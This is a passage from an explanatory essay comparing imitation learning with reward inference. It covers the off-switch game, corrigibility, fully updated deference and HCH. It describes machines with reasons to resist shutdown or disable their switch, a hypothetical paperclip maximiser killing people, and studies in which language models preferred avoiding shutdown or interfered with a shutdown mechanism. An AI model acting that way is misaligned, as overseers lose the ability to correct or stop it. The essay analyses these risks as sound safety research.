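| 25% | 25% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 17% | 17% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the chatbot was right 42.4% of the time. With a fixed $\beta$, training on choices that were right a quarter of the time produced a chatbot that was almost never right, just as a maximiser turns Ana's doughnuts on 70% of days into doughnuts every day. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better. This fits Skalse and Abate's result, since changing $\beta$ for every comparison only rescales the rewards, so the biased answer still has the highest reward.

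Changing $\beta$ for some comparisons and not others can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose three-quarters of people choose the biased answer, and let $\beta_r$ and $\beta_b$ be the values of $\beta$ for right and biased choices. If the two answers start with equal rewards, right choices raise the right answer's reward in proportion to $0.25\,\beta_r$, and biased choices lower it in proportion to $0.75\,\beta_b$. The right answer therefore ends up with the higher reward if $\beta_r$ is more than three times $\beta_b$.

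The method depends heavily on how well its language model detects the bias. Compared with a fixed $\beta$, the share of right answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias the model identified with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds that the model consistently got backwards, and reversed its scores for those, so some of the correction came from people who already knew the right answers.

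Because $\beta$ depends on which answer the person picked, the method no longer really models how people choose. It gives less weight to choices that a second model classifies as biased, so the chatbot's goal comes partly from that model. This is reasonable for the Linda question, which has a right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and argue that they do it only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. Temptation is also well documented, but research on it can't show whether Ana gave in to temptation on a particular day or simply wanted a doughnut.

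## Whether each kind of agent accepts correction

A machine that mistakes Ana's temptation for a preference will keep buying doughnuts until someone stops it, and it may have a reason to resist. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Stuart Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

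Correction includes more than shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, who called a machine "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons.

The main safety claim for reward inference is that a machine can accept correction without special programming, as long as it is unsure what the person wants. If the person tries to stop it, that is evidence that it was about to do something the person wouldn't like. Since it aims to serve the person, it then has a reason to stop.

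### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out this idea as a game between a person and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows the reward function, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and learns from what the person does. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should try to get coffee for that person, rather than come to want coffee itself.

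In one example of an assistance game, a person makes two office supplies, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot would probably respond by making 90 more, which are worth 46.8, while 50 of each are worth 50. The person does better to make one of each so that the robot makes 50 of each, which loses 0.04 now and gains 3.2 later. In an assistance game, the robot can therefore treat the person's actions, including a move towards the off switch, as information about their shared goal.

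### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose Ana's robot is considering cancelling her dinner with a friend because she seems tired. It estimates an 80% chance that cancelling would be worth 2 units to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −3. Ana knows which is true. Cancelling at once is worth $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.0$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for Ana to decide and she never makes mistakes, she allows the cancellation only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ on average.

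Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person who never errs than by choosing another option. It does better by waiting whenever it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Now suppose Ana makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. She blocks some good cancellations and allows some bad ones, so waiting is worth

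$$0.8 \times 2\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 3\,e = 1.6 - 2.2e$$

Waiting is worth more than 1.0 only if $e$ is below about 0.27. The robot acts on its belief about $e$, whether or not that belief is true. If Ana errs 5% of the time but the robot believes she errs 30% of the time, it cancels the dinner without asking. If she errs half the time but the robot believes she errs 10% of the time, it waits, although waiting is then worth only 0.5.

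The robot also becomes less tolerant of mistakes as it grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that cancelling is good | Gain from asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which it won't ask |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

These figures assume that asking has no downside. If each question took 0.1 units of Ana's attention, the robot would stop asking once it was about 97% sure, even if she never made mistakes.

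Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it will defer readily but choose poorly what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and its belief about human rationality in games with more players.

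### Obedience falls as the robot learns

As a robot learns from a person, it becomes more confident about what they want, so it should have less reason to defer to them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can obey it or do something else. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of the person does better by acting on its best estimate of what they want than by always obeying. In simulations, the robot obeyed less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

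This is a good result if the model is right. The main danger Milli and colleagues found is that the robot may not know about something the person cares about. Suppose a robot assumes that people either like coffee and want as much as possible, or dislike it and want as little as possible. If Ana orders a medium cup, neither goal makes that the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her a large or a small one. For the same reason, a robot that thinks only income and repayment history matter would override Omar's refusal to lend to the director's brother.

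In the simulations, robots that left out relevant considerations obeyed too little, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a longer list of considerations.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks its model by working out whether it would have obeyed each order if that had been its first. A robot that chooses whichever reward function makes the orders most probable should obey almost any first order that some goal on its list could justify. If it would often have disobeyed, its list is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying permanently. A trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing considerations and didn't harm the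 others.

### Errors in the program

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, and that the error may be in the part of the program that is supposed to make the robot defer.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it expects either 2 or 54. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so no orders could make the robot worth using.

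Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects a higher score from continuing. It is uncertain which outcome will occur but certain of the formula that scores the outcomes, so it doesn't treat the command as evidence that the formula is wrong.

A robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command does better. The person orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the situation where the command works, it takes that route. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too and are useless. If it exactly equals what the robot would have gained by continuing, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

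The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose wouldn't catch every such error. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. To the robot, the person seems to choose the same action every time, so its predictions seem perfect and it passes the trial. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Carey accepts the theorems about the off switch but not the assumption that the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors. The possibility of such errors is a strong reason not to rely solely on the robot's uncertainty about a person's goals to make it accept shutdown. A designer can also add a separate switch. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't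 provide one.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what Ana wants only by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Suppose Ana's robot could find out from her messages whether she would be glad to miss the dinner. If it disabled the switch, read the messages and cancelled only when that was good for her, the expected value would be 1.6 units. Leaving the decision to her is worth $1.6 - 2.2e$, which is less if she makes any mistakes.

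Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing by deferring to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. If people try to switch it off, it can ask them their favourite colour, kill them, and then make the paperclips.

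Russell replied that a machine would behave this way only if its designers had given zero probability to people wanting anything except paperclips. A machine with a broader prior would keep learning, and meanwhile would act cautiously and ask permission. Even if the true goal were missing from its list of possible goals, a goal that differed by 0.1% might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone.

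Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop asking once it no longer expected the answers to be useful enough to justify asking, even if it was still uncertain. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself now. He also believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far enough from human values to destroy everything people care about. A machine built with a perfect rule still wouldn't accept correction, though it wouldn't need any.

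According to the blog post, the disagreement may be about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. If the model is right, a machine that refuses to shut down may be doing what is best for people. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to doubt that more observation will always fix a wrong model. Suppose a machine assigns a 90% probability that Ana values a doughnut 0.85 units more than a salad, and a 10% probability that she values it 1 unit less. If both accounts predict everything she does equally well, including her complaints about the doughnuts, the probabilities never change. On average, the machine estimates that she values a doughnut about 0.67 units more than a salad, so it keeps buying doughnuts despite its uncertainty. This doesn't establish Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that every known rule leads to disaster.

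*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two proposals that don't rely on uncertainty about goals. Thornley proposes a machine that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, and Christiano suggests rewarding deference directly during training. Neither would require the machine to believe that people know better than it does.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

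The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer has an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether its code was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

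| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, a person with the old system should refuse, because running it is worth −1 on average, and a person with the new system should agree, because the average is 2. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because a person with the old system would have refused old code worth 3. So even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals can have a reason to act without asking.

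If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it observes. But in some of their games, partial improvements make the AI ask less often, whether the person gets better information or the AI becomes able to send more messages.

The AI is right to bypass the person in these examples, but a real person might be unable to tell this AI from one with a faulty goal, because both act without asking and for reasons the person can't see.

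### Corrections in Minecraft

Most experiments with assistance games have used a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant has to infer the player's plan for a house from what the player does, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans.

The assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert.

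This result is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems, because the researchers had recordings of only nine sessions with the expert, and a perfect copy would presumably also have scored about 4.0. The winning assistant also relied on imitation. It practised with a simulated player that combined planning with copying real players, because models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly.

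A correction to a wall is also easier for the assistant to accept than shutdown, because the correction helps it finish the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own building could have an incentive to stop the player from building. Their main design avoids this by rewarding the assistant and the player for each other's work.

### What a copy of a person would do

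An imitator responds to an order to stop as it predicts the demonstrator would. It doesn't work out whether shutdown would serve a goal, so it has no general reason to avoid shutdown, unless training has produced a hidden planner of the kind Krueger worried about. It also has no general reason to accept shutdown, and would resist if it predicted that the demonstrator would.

The bank picked Omar because he stands up to directors, which may make his copy harder to correct. The copy might treat a director's order to shut down the way Omar treats the order to approve the brother's loan. Sometimes that would be right, since a director might want to switch off the copy to hide a fraud it had noticed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* allows for this by examining which shutdown behaviour is desirable in which circumstances. But the bank also has to be able to stop the copy when it is wrong, and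 Omar is probably sure of himself in some of those cases too. A copy of a more compliant employee would be easier to switch off, but also easier to pressure into approving a bad loan.

The copy's response also depends on which human situation it takes shutdown to resemble. Omar goes home if a manager tells him to stop work on a file, but he would fight back or run away if someone tried to kill him. Suppose the copy treats 95% of shutdown orders like the manager's instruction and accepts 99% of those, but treats the other 5% as threats to its life and accepts only 20% of them. It would accept about 95% of orders overall and have a 60% chance of passing a test of ten independent orders without refusing any. The refusals could be serious, because people who fear for their lives may lie or hide, and a machine that did the same would be harder to stop the next time.

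A copy of a person could resist retraining more than shutdown. Omar would accept a new lending policy, but he probably wouldn't let his employer change what he cares about. A copy of him might also object if it understood that engineers were about to change what it cares about.

Evidence from language models is indirect, because developers usually combine imitation with training on people's judgements of the models' answers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises two studies. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models with more of this additional training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This suggests that the training may contribute to resistance to shutdown, but the larger models in that study also expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals. In 2026, Schlatter and colleagues gave models an unfinished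 task in a setting with a shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism. Neither study shows how a copy of one particular person would behave.

Omar's loan files probably contain few examples of anyone telling him to stop, and none of anyone switching him off. The bank could fill some of this gap by asking him to play a software assistant and recording how he responds when an engineer tells him to stop halfway through a task. The imitator could learn from these recordings when to stop and when to carry on, so the bank wouldn't have to decide how much stopping is worth, as it would with Carey's rewards for shutdown.

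However, Omar knows that he will go home after the recording, so he loses nothing by stopping. The copy might come across messages in which engineers discuss deleting it, and the recordings wouldn't show what Omar would do in that situation. If all its models predicted that Omar would resist, even Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator would resist without asking him.

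## Whether imitation limits capability

A copy of Omar that resisted shutdown would be less dangerous if it could do no more than Omar can. This limit on ability is part of the safety case for imitation, but it is also a commercial objection, because a bank may want better decisions than Omar's.

For a perfect imitator the limit is exact. Write $h$ for a whole course of events, from the starting state through every action and later state. Given the starting state, its probability is

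$$P(h) = \prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

A perfect imitator has the same policy $\pi$ as the demonstrator, and the probabilities $p$ describe the world, which is the same for both. Any given course of events is therefore as likely with the imitator acting as with the demonstrator, so the imitator achieves each outcome as often as the demonstrator does. If Omar catches 70% of frauds, a perfect copy of him also catches 70%, and it earns the same average reward as he does under any reward function. This assumes, as Cohen and colleagues' guarantees do, that the world reacts to the copy as it reacts to Omar.

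The ceiling applies to a single attempt at a task. The copy can still work all night, cost less than Omar or join a large group of copies. The ceiling also limits how often the copy achieves a result, rather than which results are possible. If a mathematician would solve a certain problem in one attempt out of a thousand, a perfect copy would solve it at the same rate.

### What reward inference adds

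Better prediction can't take a system past this ceiling because, as Christiano points out, even a perfectly accurate model of a person only leads to mimicry. Any advantage of reward inference over the person has to come from its model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine discards and which it keeps. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good copies of experts anyway, so he is most interested in what designers need to know beyond that.

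A maximiser's choice of action can depend heavily on the error model. In a one-step choice, with a Boltzmann model and a positive $\beta$, it always takes the action that the person took most often, as it did with Ana's doughnuts.

Suppose 90 of every 100 applications that Omar sees are ordinary, and he decides 90% of these correctly. The other 10 come with a misleading credit report, and he decides 60% of these wrongly. Omar gets $81 + 4 = 85$ decisions right. If the maximiser treats each kind of application as a recurring choice with one right answer, it gets all 90 ordinary ones right and all 10 misleading ones wrong. It avoids Omar's occasional errors on ordinary applications but always repeats his usual error on misleading ones. If 20 applications in 100 were misleading, he and the maximiser would both get 80 right, and with more than 20 the maximiser would do worse than he does.

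The average also doesn't show a change that matters for safety. A fraudster who uses a misleading report fails 40% of the time against Omar but always succeeds against the maximiser.

A rationality model that included people's tendency to trust such reports could correct this mistake. In longer tasks, a maximiser could also benefit from planning further ahead than the person did. But in a familiar environment, this helps only if the rationality model treats the person's short-sightedness as a mistake rather than a preference.

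### Less random copies and groups of people

A designer can remove random slips without inferring a reward at all. The usual method is to lower the "temperature", $\tau$, at which an imitator samples its actions:

$$P_\tau(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}P(a')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is ordinary imitation, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the system comes closer to always taking the most probable action. At $\tau = 0.5$, Omar's copy correctly decides 98.8% of the ordinary applications and 30.8% of the misleading ones. Overall it gets about 92 out of 100 right, more than either Omar or the maximiser.

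For a one-step choice, lowering an imitator's temperature is the same as fitting a Boltzmann model, the standard model of human error, and then acting with a higher $\beta$. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. In this simple case, reward inference with a Boltzmann model gives a designer nothing they couldn't get by making an imitator less random.

Another way past the ceiling is to combine several people's judgement. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability

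$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.68$$

With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of five would be right 32% of the time. If all the judges trusted the same misleading report, they would make the same mistake, so adding more wouldn't help.

This is why pooling helps little when the target is one person. The bank could draw five decisions from the copy of Omar on each application and take the majority. If Omar has a 60% chance of being right on every application, the majority is right 68% of the time. If he always gets the same 60 applications in 100 right and the other 40 wrong, the majority is right on only 60. Real people are somewhere in between, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify chess players from their blunders alone, which suggests that many mistakes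 are consistent.

Combining Omar's decisions with his colleagues' would correct more of his mistakes, but the result would no longer be a copy of him. If he would refuse the loan to the director's brother and four colleagues would approve it, a majority vote would approve it, and the bank would lose the judgement it chose him for.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that imitates a group can outperform every member of it. They started with about a billion online chess games and trained language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model learned only from players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish,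 a chess program, at three levels of strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, the model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. By the usual rating formula, it would score over 90% against the best players it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

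The imitator needed low-temperature sampling to beat the best expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that an imitator that samples from the average of several experts without lowering the temperature can't beat the best of them, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. If doctors answered mostly within their own specialties, an imitator of the whole group could do better across all of medicine than any one of them, even without a lowered temperature.

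The improvement in chess varied by position. Compared with normal sampling, a temperature of 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is often a good one.

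Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. The moves in the third model's data did vary less in common positions, but three models are too few to be sure that this was the cause.

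A low-temperature copy of one person can provably beat that person if the person plays perfectly except for occasional completely random moves. No real player is like this, and the more a person's errors form a pattern, the less a low temperature helps.

The study is good evidence that a model trained by imitation can outperform its best demonstrator. But the model only improved from weak play to roughly the strength of Stockfish at level 1, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues rated at 1552. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

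### Learning from results instead of people

Reinforcement learning is a more powerful way to surpass the demonstrator. A system makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the system can then find by chance a strategy that appears in no demonstration and learn to use it, so the demonstrator's ability no longer limits it.

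The best-known examples come from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won every game of a match against the version that had beaten Lee. Human games had given AlphaGo a useful start but turned out to be unnecessary.

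In Go, nobody needs to infer the reward, because the rules determine who wins. In 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed extending the approach far beyond games. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes their proposal as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025) reports that they see this as the path to superhuman intelligence. The proposal gives up the main attraction of imitation, that a person's behaviour limits what the machine does.

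### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what they learned by imitation. Developers first train these models to predict text written mostly by people, and then often reward them for correct answers in mathematics or programming. One way to measure the effect is to count a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $k = 1$ this measures reliability, and with a large $k$ it shows which problems the model can solve at all.

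Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, they found a sound solution for 24.

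*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a model could solve after training but had got wrong before. The original model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more common, sampling at a lower temperature might have the same effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Sampling that favoured the model's more probable answers raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On harder competition problems, such sampling gave no consistent improvement.

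They then let the original model write each solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token, a word or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of tokens. The table shows the results for 120 competition problems:

| Who chooses the tokens | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
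| Original model, with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model's advantage came mostly from a small number of choices that the original model would rarely have made. That advantage can still be large. Suppose a proof needs 20 good decisions in a row and a model makes each one half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, the model will complete the proof in 36% of attempts, even though it was already capable of every step before training.

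The main obstacle is a problem that the model never solves during training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a common training method compares each attempt's score with the average score of its group. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would learn from only about 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts.

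Cai and colleagues got around this by first training models on a teacher's worked solutions to a few very hard problems. The share of problems the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points with the teacher's examples, but fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also found that copying a stronger model can add new patterns of reasoning. In these experiments, imitation was therefore better than reinforcement learning at introducing abilities, provided a more capable teacher was available.

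There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities by itself. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which models had learned two operations separately but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine them, and they could do so in new settings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a longer training run, ProRL, that extended what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others.

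Qu argues that no single answer settles the disagreement, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, training makes success more common. If it has mastered the parts but rarely puts them together, training may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the parts, it probably needs examples first. In Qu's tests on three small language models, some that performed every part reliably still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to start helping. Qu's account seems the best reading of the evidence, and it explains why researchers who start from different models get different results.

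### Mathematics that people had not solved

By December 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, including the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space, and the problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude constructed an operator that maps no such part into itself. Claude also wrote the five-page proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the Lean version passed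 three separate proof checkers.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 earlier in the year to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials.

These results show that a system that starts by learning from human writing can go beyond what people have achieved. They don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Claude built on existing work on the invariant subspace problem, including a construction that OpenAI had used in October for a related result. A good imitator of mathematicians might also combine other people's ideas.

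Extensive search also plays a part. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Anthropic described this process in detail but didn't explain how it trained the model. The experiments designed to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning used much smaller models, so their results may not apply to the systems that solved these problems.

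Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can check a proof, which gives a system a reliable score to learn from and a way to discard failed attempts. The bank has no such test for Omar's decisions. It can see years later whether a customer repaid, but a loan to the director's brother could be corrupt even if he repaid it in full. To train a system to make better decisions than Omar's, the bank would need another source for the score, and reward inference is one candidate.

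### What Google's route model improved

The Google Maps model suggests that reward inference can produce useful results at scale. The usual description of those results as a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is misleading, because *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the route a person had taken.

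The model gives every segment of road a score, based on features such as expected travel time, distance and road surface, plus an adjustment for that particular segment. A search program then finds the route with the highest total. The researchers compared it with a system that looks for the fastest route but applies hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads:

| Trips in the test | Measure | Hand-tuned system | Learned reward |
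|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | Exact matches | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Driving, worldwide | Average overlap with the person's route | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Mopeds and scooters, test cities | Exact matches | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters, test cities | Average overlap with the person's route | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The 16% and 24% are relative increases in exact matches, equal to about 7 percentage points for driving and 11 for mopeds and scooters. The overlap with people's routes improved much less, by about 3 and 4 points.

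Closer agreement with drivers is often a real improvement. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned system therefore sent people on a long detour along a narrow road. The model learned from drivers' behaviour to give the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the error. A system that took this reward to mean that drivers like the gate would be wrong.

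The test can't show whether the model finds better routes than people do. If drivers habitually took a slow road and the model found one they would prefer, the test would count the new route as an error. The drivers also had Google's navigation switched on, so some were probably following routes suggested by an earlier version of the system. The researchers removed many poor routes from the data, but they acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what people want.

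The choice of rationality model made little difference. The best version assumed that drivers weigh many alternatives for the next ten road segments and expect to follow the single best route after that. In the test cities, it matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for a maximum-entropy model that includes every alternative all the way to the destination. Neither model describes a systematic mistake, such as overlooking a good road, so neither provides the kind of correction that Christiano considers essential for doing better than people.

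The researchers inferred rewards instead of copying drivers directly for a practical reason: a driving policy needs a different set of choices for every destination, while one set of road scores works for all of them. With 200 million road segments, this saves a great deal of computation and lets the system plan trips that nobody in the data has made. That is an advantage over simple imitation, even if each recommended route is no better than one an experienced local driver would choose. To find out whether the recommended routes are better, Google would have to let drivers try both kinds of route and compare their travel times and preferences.

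## Many copies of one person working together

A perfect copy of Omar does no better than he does in a single attempt, but a bank that has one copy can run thousands. Suppose a shipping company with 200 subsidiaries asks for a large loan. Omar would need months to read all the accounts, while a thousand copies of him could read them in a day. If the copies could combine their findings, the bank might get a better decision than Omar could make alone, even though each copy does only what he would do.

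Christiano has proposed having many copies of one person work together as a way to build AI systems far more capable than people. The proposal's appeal for safety is that nobody has to write down or infer a reward function. Adding copies of someone people already trust makes the system more capable.

### A person who can consult copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes a person with a machine that answers each question exactly as the person would if they had the same machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the most precise definition available of what someone would conclude after enough careful thought, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

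Write $H(Q,M)$ for the person's answer to question $Q$ when they can consult a machine $M$. HCH is a machine for which, whatever the question,

$$M(Q) = H(Q,M)$$

A commenter on the essay noted that many machines probably satisfy this condition, and some of them might be strange. For example, if the person always passes a certain question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, any answer to that question satisfies the condition. A tree of copies with a bottom level avoids this problem. Let $M_0$ be the person alone, and let $M_{n+1}(Q) = H(Q,M_n)$. The copies at the bottom answer without help, which settles the answers at every level above.

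The Omar at the top of such a tree could ask five copies whether the shipping company's accounts are consistent, who really owns it, what its ships would sell for at auction, whether earlier lenders got their money back, and what else could go wrong. The copy who values the ships could ask five more about different parts of the fleet. With three levels of copies below the top, the tree has $1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156$ workers.

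### One round of iterated amplification

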